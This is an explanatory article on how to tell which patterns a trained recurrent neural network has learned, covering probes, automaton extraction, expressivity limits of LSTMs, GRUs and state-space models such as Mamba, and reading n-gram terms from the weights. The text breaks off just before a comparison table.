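# Which patterns a trained recurrent neural network has learned, and how to test for them

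## What does it mean for a recurrent network to embed a pattern?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a machine-learning model for sequences such as text, sensor readings or strings of symbols. It processes one item at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, called the hidden state, by the same rule after each item. This list holds everything the network retains from earlier items. Researchers have trained RNNs to translate text, predict the next word and classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

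Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $y_t$ for the output. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, give the general form:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are the same at every step, so a trained network applies the same weights to the five-hundredth word as to the first. If it responds differently to the same word at two different steps, the difference comes from the hidden state.

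In the plain version, which goes back to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990, three weight matrices do the job:

$$h_t = \sigma(V h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W h_t + c.$$

$V$ carries the old hidden state forward, $U$ brings in the new input and $W$ turns the hidden state into an output, while $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. It is usually tanh, which squeezes the number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (The letters in the first equation are those of Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*.)

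Training signals in plain recurrent networks tend to vanish or explode over long sequences. To reduce this problem, gated networks, chiefly the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add learned multipliers that set how much of the old hidden state carries over at each step. Linear recurrent layers, which include state-space models such as Mamba, use the update $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$, with no nonlinearity between one hidden state and the next.

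*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) describes the weight matrix as the RNN's program. Training produces this program by adjusting the weights until the outputs are right, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how the program works. Explaining the program means listing the network's input-conditioned patterns. Each pattern is a rule that ties a class of input histories to a particular effect on the hidden state or the output. One such rule would be that a positive word after "not" pushes the output towards "unfavourable".

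### Streaming parity

The remaining terms are easier to define with a small example, the streaming parity task. The network receives 0s and 1s, and after each symbol it must output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1.

A plain ReLU network with two hidden units, $r$ and $s$, can do this exactly. Both start at zero, and the weights are

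$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = c = 0.$$

Multiplying out gives $\text{ReLU}(y_{t-1} - x_t)$ for the new $r$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_t - y_{t-1})$ for the new $s$. At least one of them is always zero, so their sum, the output, is $|y_{t-1} - x_t|$. The output flips when the input is 1 and stays the same when it is 0. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the hidden state $(r, s)$ takes the values $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$.

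### Representable, embedded, used

A pattern is *representable* by an architecture if some setting of the architecture's weights would produce it. The two-unit network shows that plain ReLU networks can represent parity, but it isn't evidence that any trained network has learned parity.

Whether a recurrent network can represent a pattern depends on its architecture, sometimes on the sign of a single number. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a linear recurrence on one number that computes parity, which is whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. The recurrence multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1 when the input is 1, and leaves the state unchanged when the input is 0. The paper also proves that a linear RNN of finite precision cannot solve parity at every length if its transition matrices have only non-negative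 real eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction, and a negative one flips it.) The proof uses an input of all 1s. With only non-negative real eigenvalues, the state either settles down or drifts off in one direction, and after enough steps finite precision cannot separate odd counts from even ones. This limit applies to Mamba in its standard form.

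The exact conditions of such theorems matter. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) points out that the argument relies entirely on the all-1s string, and that adding one layer with fixed negative eigenvalues is enough to compute that string's parity correctly. The theorem then no longer rules out the combined network, but this doesn't show that the network can compute parity for every string.

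A pattern is *embedded* in a network if the network's actual weights produce it, whether or not the test data ever trigger it. In some of van Rossem and Saxe's training runs on parity, the network fitted every training string but scored at chance on strings of length 100. The hidden states of such a network form a tree with a separate branch for each training string, which is in effect a lookup table for short strings. A table covering all binary strings up to length 10 has 2,047 entries, counting the empty string. The network has embedded these very narrow patterns, but it has not embedded parity.

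A pattern is *used* if removing or altering it changes the network's output in the way the pattern predicts. A network can embed parity without using it. For example, we can take a network that outputs only the latest symbol and add the two units $r$ and $s$ to its hidden state, with zeros in the matching columns of $W$ and no connections from them to the other units. The hidden state then contains the parity of the input at every step, but removing the parity would not change the network's output.

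Because a recurrent network carries its hidden state forward, a number in that state may have no effect on the output at step 10 but determine the output at step 50. A pattern therefore counts as unused only if it also has no effect on later outputs.

### Information that is there and information the network acts on

The usual way to look for information in a hidden state is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from the hidden states of an already trained network. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) includes among its early examples a 2016 study that predicted grammatical properties from the hidden states of a recurrent translation network. If the probe succeeds, the information is *decodable*. A probe on the padded network above would predict parity with perfect accuracy, but this result would not explain the network's behaviour.

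In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment on real text that comes closest to this. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset, they kept only the pairs whose main verbs are all in the past tense, 69,652 of them for training, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained bidirectional LSTMs, which process each sentence in both directions, on these pairs, froze the weights, and then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense.

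The probes reached 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was about the same as for networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 62–63%, still above chance for a property that didn't help with the task. In a companion experiment with artificial strings, Ravichander and Belinkov's team inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. Probes detected the letter well above chance even though it had no bearing on the answer, but they did less well on networks with fewer hidden units.

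The tense result does not establish that the networks' answers are independent of tense, even though the networks did not need to rely on it. Present-tense sentences might change the answers, and a probe cannot determine whether they would.

More recent work assumes that a network can contain information it does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of what information is available, not of what has a causal role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. It also notes that a probe may fail because the information is absent or only because the probe is too simple to extract it.

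### Four ways to state a candidate

A candidate is a hypothesis precise enough to be wrong about a given network. "The network has learned something about negation" is too vague to test. Candidates usually take one of four forms, and parity can illustrate all of them.

The first form is the n-gram term: the part of the hidden state that one run of consecutive inputs, ending at the current step, contributes. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, derive it from the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in the hidden state changes the next hidden state. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is $\partial f_i / \partial h_j$. Let $A(x)$ be the Jacobian for input $x$ at a hidden state of zero, and let $u(x) = f(\mathbf{0}, x)$ be the response to $x$ from that same starting point. For small hidden states, $h_t \approx u(x_t) + A(x_t)h_{t-1}$. Applying this again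 and again, from $h_0 = \mathbf{0}$, gives

$$h_t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{t} A(x_t)A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,u(x_i),$$

with one term for each run $x_i, \dots, x_t$. For Grazzi and colleagues' one-number recurrence the formula is exact. On 1, 0, 1, 1 the four terms are 1, 0, −1 and 1, which add up to 1. Each 1 in the input contributes plus or minus one, depending on whether an even or odd number of 1s comes after it. The approximation is less trustworthy for nonlinear networks whose hidden states are large.

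Automaton states are the form closest to ordinary programming. A finite automaton has finitely many states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For tasks like parity, it also assigns an output to each state. Parity needs two states, *even* and *odd*. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A network implements an automaton if its hidden states can be grouped into the automaton's states so that every update agrees with the table. In the two-unit network, $(0,0)$ is *even*, while $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are both *odd*. The two *odd* vectors can be treated as one state because every possible continuation of the input produces the same outputs from either.

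Candidates of the third kind describe the dynamics, especially the fixed points. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged while the input is held constant, so that $h^* = f(h^*, x)$. The Jacobian at that point describes how small displacements from it change. Displacements along a direction with an eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size shrink, and those with an eigenvalue larger than 1 in size grow. Those with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 stay the same, which is how a network can store a quantity. While the two-unit network receives 0s, every state $(k, 0)$ with $k \geq 0$ is a fixed point, and for positive $k$ the eigenvalue along that line is 1. While it receives 1s, its only fixed point is $(0, \tfrac12)$, with an eigenvalue of −1, and the state keeps alternating between opposite sides of that point, as in the linear recurrence. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues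 (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found an approximate line of fixed points in networks trained on reviews. Favourable and unfavourable words move the hidden state in opposite directions along this line.

The last form specifies the variables of an algorithm and the part of the hidden state that carries each one. For parity, one algorithm keeps a single bit and flips it at each 1. Another counts the 1s and outputs the remainder after division by 2. A candidate of this kind predicts what should happen if an experimenter overwrites a variable mid-sequence. Interventions that test whether the network uses a pattern are based on these predictions.

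### Why good test accuracy does not settle the question

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) report that an LSTM they trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their search method, which compares the network with a series of proposed automata, then found within seconds that the network accepts "25.net" as an email address. The network also accepts "5x.nem", and neither string contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues call cases like this "annoyingly frequent".

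If a parity network passes a test on every string up to length 10, the result is still compatible with all $2^{2048}$ ways of labelling the 2,048 strings of length 11. Longer test strings help because they immediately expose a lookup table, but they do not expose a rule that differs from parity only on rare inputs. For example, an automaton with 42 states can output the parity until it has read twenty 0s in a row, and the opposite from then on. Only about one in 25,000 random strings of length 100 contains such a run.

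A finite test could distinguish between rival rules if their size were limited. If two automata with $m$ and $n$ states accept different sets of strings, they must disagree on some string shorter than $m + n$. But even for 2 and 42 states, this means checking about 17 trillion strings, and someone testing a trained network doesn't know in advance how many states to allow for.

Even if the outputs matched on every string anyone could try, we still wouldn't know the algorithm. Herrmann and colleagues note that a method that only feeds in inputs and records outputs cannot tell apart two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The network that flips a bit and the network that keeps a total give the same outputs until the total reaches 16,777,216. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the total sticks there because the format cannot represent the next whole number, and the output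 never changes again. A test set would need a string with more than sixteen million 1s to reveal the difference. Inspecting the hidden state after the first three 1s would also reveal it, since the state is 1 in the network that flips a bit and 3 in the network that keeps a total.

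## How many patterns could a recurrent network represent?

One way to measure the space of possible patterns is to count the input fragments that a pattern could depend on. A vocabulary of $|V|$ words allows $|V|^n$ different runs of $n$ words, or n-grams. For 50,000 words, that makes 2.5 billion two-word runs and $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-word runs (trigrams). Grazzi and colleagues trained their language models on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. A text of 100 billion words contains at most 100 billion different trigrams, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible ones, but a network trained on it will respond in some way to all the others too. A pattern can also cover any set of trigrams, so even if its effect were only a yes or a no, there would be $2^{1.25 \times 10^{14}}$ possible patterns.

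We can also count the on/off settings of the network's units. At each step, a ReLU unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), so $d$ units have at most $2^d$ settings per step and $2^{dT}$ sequences of settings over $T$ steps. For 100 units and 20 steps, the bound is $2^{2000}$, or about $10^{602}$, but a million 20-word sentences can produce at most a million of these sequences. For all inputs that produce the same sequence, the hidden state is the same linear function of the inputs plus a constant, so we can analyse a ReLU network one region of inputs at a time.

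The bound is very loose, though. In the two-unit parity network, the two units are never on together, so only three of the four settings occur. The starting state and the input string fix every later setting, so strings of 11 symbols produce only 2,048 sequences of settings, while the bound allows 4,194,304. For 20 words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, a given start can lead to at most about $10^{94}$ sequences, far fewer than $10^{602}$ but still far more than any data set contains.

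Parameter storage gives a much tighter limit. An architecture with $p$ parameters of $b$ bits each allows at most $2^{bp}$ different networks. The number of functions is smaller, because renumbering the hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Ten million 16-bit parameters hold $1.6 \times 10^8$ bits. Storing an independent yes or no for every trigram would take $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ bits, about 780,000 times as many, and even bigrams would take 2.5 billion.

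Such a network could still get every trigram right. The rule "yes if the third word repeats the first" gives an answer for all of them and takes very little storage. But the answers cannot all be unrelated, so what the network has learned about trigrams must consist mostly of rules that each cover many trigrams, plus a limited number of exceptions. A full description of these rules and exceptions could take as many as 160 million bits.

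### Unlimited precision and finite precision

In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the best-known theorem about recurrent networks, which is that plain recurrent networks are Turing-complete. With suitable weights, they can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory could. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that the proof assumes the hidden state has infinite precision and the network can go on computing for any length of time after reading the whole input.

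The network's infinitely precise numbers serve as the computer's memory. In one version of the construction, a single number $g$ stores a stack of binary digits, and the network pushes a 0 onto the stack by replacing $g$ with $g/4 + 1/4$. Each push uses two more binary places. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number runs out of room after roughly 15 pushes. They add that training is unlikely to produce such carefully arranged weights.

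With finite precision, the hidden state can take only finitely many values. A thousand 16-bit numbers have $2^{16000}$ possible values, and there are more histories of 1,026 words than that, so at least two of these histories must lead to the same hidden state. From then on, the network treats them identically. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that plain networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that some finite automaton accepts. The construction uses one hidden unit for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. The 42-state automaton from the previous section, which agrees with parity until it has read twenty 0s in a row, has two input symbols and so needs 84 units. A small network can therefore represent either parity or this automaton's pattern, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than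 the other.

### Which networks can count?

Similar-looking architectures can differ in what they count. The standard test language is $a^nb^n$, some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. No finite automaton recognises it for every $n$, but a single counter that goes up at each *a* and down at each *b* is enough.

An LSTM has a natural place for the counter. Besides its output state, it keeps a memory vector $c_t$ with the update

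$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1 and a proposal of 1 or −1, the memory counts up or down by one. With $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$, it holds its value. The corresponding update in a GRU is

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t,$$

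a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1. The result never leaves that range, so a GRU can count only by packing ever finer distinctions into it. The same goes for plain networks with tanh. ReLU networks can count, with one unit for the increases and another for the decreases.

Weiss and colleagues then trained a ten-unit LSTM and a ten-unit GRU on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$. The GRU made errors within its training range and accepted strings with one *b* too many once $n$ passed 38. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

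Beyond $n = 256$, the LSTM began to reject $a^nb^n$ and accept $a^nb^{n+1}$. Its gates came close to 0 and 1 but did not reach them, so the steps up and down were not quite equal. If each *a* added 0.99 and each *b* subtracted 0.98, the count would be off by one after a hundred of each. The network learned a counter with a small error at each step, and it matches $a^nb^n$ only while the accumulated error is small.

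A perfect counter with a fixed number of bits runs out too, as the running total in the previous section did at 16,777,216. The claim that LSTMs can count without limit assumes that the number of bits grows with the length of the input, even if only logarithmically. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, observe that the literature has reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. They start by specifying the arithmetic exactly, and they regard it as an open question which assumptions best fit the language models in use.

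*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) sorts architectures by how their memory grows with input length. It analyses *saturated* networks, the limit as all weights are multiplied by an ever larger number, where each gate is either fully open or fully closed. If such a network can reach $2^{T(n)}$ different internal configurations on strings of length up to $n$, it has $T(n)$ bits of memory. $T(n)$ is constant for plain tanh networks and GRUs, and grows like $\log n$ for LSTMs, which is enough for counters. Keeping every input string distinct requires memory that grows in proportion to $n$, which none of these networks has, but a network with an added stack can have it.

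Networks with the same amount of memory can still differ in which patterns they recognize. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) is a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few inputs. Like the LSTM, it has $\log n$ bits of memory, but it cannot change its behaviour when a counter reaches zero. Suppose the task is to accept any string that begins with some $a^nb^n$, whatever follows. The LSTM can detect the match when it happens and remember it. A one-layer QRNN keeps adjusting its counters, and Merrill and colleagues prove that no readout of its final state, however powerful, can recover the answer for every string.

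Their experiments mostly fit the theory. One exception involved the language of strings in which the numbers of *a*s and *b*s differ by less than five. Under the saturated theory, a one-layer QRNN with a linear readout cannot recognise this language across all string lengths, but the theory doesn't rule out success at a particular length. In the corrected experiments, the trained QRNN reached 100% at length 64, the training length, then fell off sooner than the other networks on longer strings.

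### What linear recurrent networks cannot track

Linear recurrent layers are fast to train because, without a nonlinearity between hidden states, their steps can run in parallel. But the lack of a nonlinearity also limits which states they can track. For example, a network might be given a row of five balls and a long list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3". To know where ball 5 ends up, it must track a permutation of five objects, a task called $S_5$.

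Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove a limit on this kind of tracking for S4 and Mamba, two widely used state-space models. Their proof starts by writing the hidden state as a sum of n-gram terms, which contain products of transition matrices. The transition matrix is the same at every step in S4 and diagonal in Mamba, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute these products for inputs of any length, as long as the circuit may get wider. Everything these models compute therefore falls in TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve. Tracking $S_5$ is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no S4 or Mamba network with a fixed number of layers can track $S_5$ at every length.

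The theorem depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The 2024 proof allows numerical precision of a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* extends the limit to precision that grows polynomially. An earlier claim that linear models can simulate any recurrent network doesn't contradict these results, because it assumed infinitely many layers. The theorem doesn't rule out parity, which is in TC⁰, but the separate argument about non-negative eigenvalues rules it out for standard Mamba.

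Merrill and colleagues tested whether the limit shows up in training by comparing three tasks with 60 possible states each: addition modulo 60, a group of permutations as hard as $S_5$, and an intermediate group in which order matters but which TC⁰ circuits can handle. One-layer plain recurrent networks learned all three. The models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew longer, for both the intermediate and the hard group. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether these models were unable to represent the intermediate task or only failed to learn it.

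Tracking the intermediate group includes counting modulo 5. Grazzi and colleagues later proved that a finite-precision linear network whose diagonal matrices have only real entries cannot count modulo 5 at every length, and this result applies to Mamba. The same theorem also rules out addition modulo 60, but the experiment did not show the same growing need for layers on that task, so the theorem alone cannot explain the experiment's result.

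### Getting state tracking back

Letting eigenvalues go down to −1 is enough for parity but not for counting modulo 3. If a network reads only 1s and its transition matrix has only real eigenvalues, its state ends up alternating between at most two values, and the task needs three. A 120-degree rotation would give three, but it has complex eigenvalues. DeltaNet, a linear model with non-diagonal matrices, can produce the rotation by combining two reflections, since each of its matrices can be a reflection if the eigenvalue range is extended to −1. Swapping two objects is also a reflection, so DeltaNet can represent chains of swaps directly.

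Grazzi and colleagues prove that linear networks can recognise every regular language if their matrices are products of enough factors of this kind. Under their proof, a network may need up to $2^{|Q|}$ layers for an automaton with $|Q|$ states, which is over four trillion layers for 42 states. They suspect that far fewer would be enough.

In their training runs, the wider eigenvalue range raised Mamba and DeltaNet from guessing to perfect scores on parity. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 256. On modular arithmetic, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DeltaNet's score rose from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba's rose only from 0.10 to 0.24. When the inputs were only swaps, a single layer of the modified DeltaNet learned to track five objects. When the inputs included all permutations, every model failed on complete sequences before length 30.

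Another remedy is to let the input choose an arbitrary matrix. Merrill and colleagues show that one layer then suffices for any regular language, but *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) says this takes a prohibitive amount of computation and memory, and uses sparse matrices as a compromise. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) cites a recent proof that DeltaNet and a similar model, RWKV-7, can solve problems that are complete for a class called PNC¹, which contains NC¹. It also notes that linear models trade accurate recall of long inputs for a state of fixed size.

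Adding layers also helps diagonal models, up to a limit that is now known exactly. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) study models whose diagonal matrices depend on the input and may have complex entries. With $k$ layers and finite precision, such a model can track a group of reversible operations if and only if the group splits into $k$ successive stages, and the order of operations makes no difference within each stage. Permutations of three objects split into two stages: whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and how far the objects have rotated. Two layers are therefore necessary and sufficient to track them. Permutations of five objects can't be split this way, so no number of layers is enough, and this time the proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture.

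### From representable to learned

Theorems like these can rule out patterns that a network might have learned. No setting of a standard Mamba network's weights implements an exact parity rule, so there is no need to search for one. If the network passes parity tests up to some length, it must be computing something else that gives the same answers on those tests. But these theorems can't show that a particular network has learned a pattern, and trained networks often haven't learned what they could represent. For example, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports that recurrent networks with a stack failed on an equation-solving task they should have been able to solve.

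Permutations of three objects show the gap between what a model can represent and what it learns. Shakerinava and colleagues found that multi-layer diagonal models often failed to learn groups in which order matters, including ones they can represent. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a range of recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. For each model, they searched over sizes, learning rates and random seeds and kept the best result. The numbers below are the longest test lengths at which two-layer models still reached 90% accuracy. "Failed" means that training never reached length 60.

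| Two-layer model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | failed |
| Negative Mamba (eigenvalues down to −1) | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| AUSSM (complex diagonal) | failed | 100 | failed |
| Token-gated RNN (linear in the hidden state) | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Plain tanh RNN | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Negative Mamba did better than AUSSM on permutations, although the theorems suggest the opposite. Two layers of AUSSM should be sufficient for the task, but training failed. Negative Mamba reached length 200, even though rotating three objects amounts to counting modulo 3, which it cannot do at every length. AUSSM also failed to learn parity with two layers, although a one-layer version reached length 1,000.

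Chung and colleagues trace much of this to errors in the hidden state. In the one-number parity recurrence, for example, a 1 turns $h$ into $1 - h$. If the state is 0.1 where it should be 0, two 1s take it to 0.9 and back to 0.1, so the error remains. They prove that in every linear recurrence that preserves its states exactly, any sequence of inputs that should leave all the states unchanged also leaves unchanged any error that points from one state towards another. If training leaves a bias of 0.001 per step and the states are at 0 and 1, the error reaches the halfway point after 500 steps, and the network starts to confuse *even* with *odd*.

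A nonlinear network can pull a slightly wrong state back to the right one, but some don't. The two-unit ReLU network from the previous section, for example, preserves an error of 0.1. To test whether trained networks correct errors, Chung and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at step 20 of the permutation task and tracked its difference from an undisturbed run. In the tanh network the difference shrank quickly. It also shrank in Mamba and Negative Mamba, but only because their updates shrink all differences, including those between states the network has to tell apart. The difference grew in the token-gated network, whose two-layer version matched the tanh network up to length 1,000.

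## Which input fragments can be read from the weights?

The limits in the previous section apply to whole architectures. To find out what one trained network has learned, we can start with its weights, which determine its response to every possible input, including inputs that no test set contains. Of the four forms of candidate, the n-gram term is the easiest to compute from the weights.

### Scoring the terms

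Sun and Lu get the n-gram terms from a Taylor expansion of the update around a hidden state of zero:

$$h_t = u(x_t) + A(x_t)h_{t-1} + R(x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

As before, $u(x)$ is the network's response to $x$ from a zero hidden state, and $A(x)$ is the Jacobian there. The remainder $R$ shrinks faster than $h_{t-1}$ does, so we can drop it when hidden states are small. The hidden state is then approximately a sum with one term for each fragment $x_i, \dots, x_t$ that ends at the current step:

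$$v_{i:t} = A(x_t)\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,u(x_i).$$

The word $x_i$ adds the vector $u(x_i)$ to the hidden state, and each later word multiplies that vector by its own matrix. The resulting term depends on the words in the fragment but not on any earlier words.

A term is a vector of perhaps 300 numbers, which is hard to interpret. In a network that classifies reviews, the output layer multiplies the final hidden state by a weight vector $w$, so we can multiply each term by $w$ too. The resulting score, $w^\top v_{i:t}$, measures how far the fragment pushes the output towards "favourable", or towards "unfavourable" if the score is negative. The scores of all the fragments add up to the approximate output, apart from a constant.

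We can compute these scores without running the network on any text. For each possible last word, we compute the row vector $w^\top A(x_t)$ once, then multiply it by $u(x_{t-1})$ to score each bigram ending in that word. Sun and Lu's main data set, SST-2, is a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with labels on the phrases as well. Its vocabulary of 17,404 words allows about 303 million bigrams, which a computer can score quickly. The 5.3 trillion trigrams are harder to handle, mainly because the list would be too long for anyone to read.

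### Negation with two numbers

A linear network with a hidden state of only two numbers can handle simple negation. The first number is the polarity of the text so far, and the network outputs it unchanged. The second is a flag for negation. The vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "not", with

$$u(\text{good}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u(\text{bad}) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u(\text{not}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

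$$A(\text{good}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A(\text{bad}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A(\text{not}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The expansion is exact here because there is no remainder. "Not" raises the flag. "Good" adds 1 to the polarity, subtracts 2 if the flag is up, and then lowers the flag. "Not good" therefore scores −1, the sum of +1 from the fragment "good" and −2 from the fragment "not good". "Not bad" scores +1 in the same way.

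"Not not good" also scores −1, because the second "not" wipes out the flag and raises it again. Suppose we change one entry of one matrix:

$$A(\text{not}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the second "not" lowers the flag, and "not not good" scores +1. The difference lies entirely in the three-word term:

| Fragment of "not not good" | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
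| good | +1 | +1 |
| not good | −2 | −2 |
| not not good | 0 | +2 |
| Sum | −1 | +1 |

This architecture can represent double negation, but the original weights do not embed it. The two networks give the same output on every text in which no "not" directly follows another, so a test set containing only such texts could not distinguish them, but inspecting the bottom right entry of $A(\text{not})$ can.

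With the changed weights, each further "not" replaces the flag $s$ with $1 - s$, which is Grazzi and colleagues' one-number recurrence for parity. They prove that standard Mamba cannot compute parity, so it also cannot handle arbitrarily long runs of "not".

The example also shows that few of the patterns are independent. Each of the three words has two numbers in $u$ and four in $A$, so 18 numbers determine the scores of all fragments, including the 59,049 fragments of ten words.

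### How the architecture shapes the terms

In a trained nonlinear network, the matrices $A(x)$ come from the formula of the architecture. For the plain tanh network with recurrent matrix $V$ and input matrix $U$, leaving out constant offsets, it is

$$A(x) = \text{diag}[\tanh'(Ux)]\,V.$$

The slope $\tanh'$ is always between 0 and 1, so every word's matrix is $V$ with its rows shrunk by different amounts. Two tanh units in the same roles therefore can't implement the negation example, because shrinking the row $(1, -2)$ can't turn it into $(1, 2)$. A plain network would need extra units. For example, "good" could saturate one unit and "bad" another, so that the flag acts through a different unit in each case.

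For a GRU, let $n(x)$ be the proposed new value that $x$ produces from a zero hidden state and $z(x)$ the gate that keeps the old state. A further gate, $r(x)$, controls how much the old state influences the proposal. Sun and Lu derive

$$A(x) = \text{diag}[n' \odot (1 - z) \odot r]\,W_n - \text{diag}[n \odot z']\,W_z + \text{diag}[z],$$

where $W_n$ and $W_z$ carry the old state into the proposal and the gate, and a prime means the derivative. The last part keeps each unit's old value, and the first resembles the plain network. The middle part comes from the old state's effect on the gate, and its sign changes with $n(x)$. If "good" proposes a positive value and "bad" a negative one, the same flag can push the first down and the second up in a single unit, as in the example. An LSTM has two state vectors, so Sun and Lu stack them and get a matrix with twice as many rows and columns.

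### Where the approximation fails

The expansion can also be inaccurate for the middle part of the GRU formula. Suppose a unit starts at zero, the candidate value from "good" is 1, and the unit's gate $z$ is at 0.5, where its slope is 0.25. A raised flag adds 4 to the gate's input. This raises the gate to 0.98, so the unit's new value is 0.02 instead of 0.5, and "good" is almost erased. The linear approximation gives $0.5 - 0.25 \times 4 = -0.5$, which would reverse the sign of "good". The real gate cannot cause this reversal because it stays between 0 and 1.

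The opposite error happens with saturated units. If the input alone takes a tanh unit to $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, the slope there is only 0.07, so the old state has almost no effect in the expansion. But an old state that contributes −2 would bring the unit to 0, while the approximation gives 0.82.

The expansion can also work for nonlinear networks. The two-unit ReLU parity network has a kink at a hidden state of zero when the input is 0. Its hidden states are never negative, and the expansion is exact for every string if we take the slope on the positive side of the kink.

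Sun and Lu measured the linear formula's error on the SST-2 test set. At each step, they took the network's real previous hidden state, computed the next state exactly and with the linear formula, and divided the length of the difference by the length of the exact state. With light weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, the average error was 26.2% for the plain network, 21.7% for the GRU and 46.6% for the LSTM. With a penalty thirty times as strong, the errors fell to 17.1%, 15.1% and 33.3%.

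These errors are for a single step. The n-gram terms chain many steps together, so the error can accumulate. Sun and Lu acknowledge that it can become large, particularly for LSTMs, and that the approximation cannot fully replace the network. They also constrained the recurrent weight matrices of their standard networks during training, which tends to keep the remainder small, so the terms may be less accurate for a network trained without such constraints. Expanding around another hidden state, such as a fixed point, can reduce the error near that state, but it gives different terms.

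### Are n-gram terms enough to do the tasks?

In one of their two tests, Sun and Lu trained new networks without the remainder. These networks use the update $h_t = u(x_t) + A(x_t)h_{t-1}$, where $u$ and $A$ have the GRU's formulas but their own learned weights, so the hidden state is exactly a sum of n-gram terms. The table compares these networks with ordinary GRUs on test data, averaged over three runs, or five for perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next word, and lower is better. The F1 score combines missed items and false alarms.

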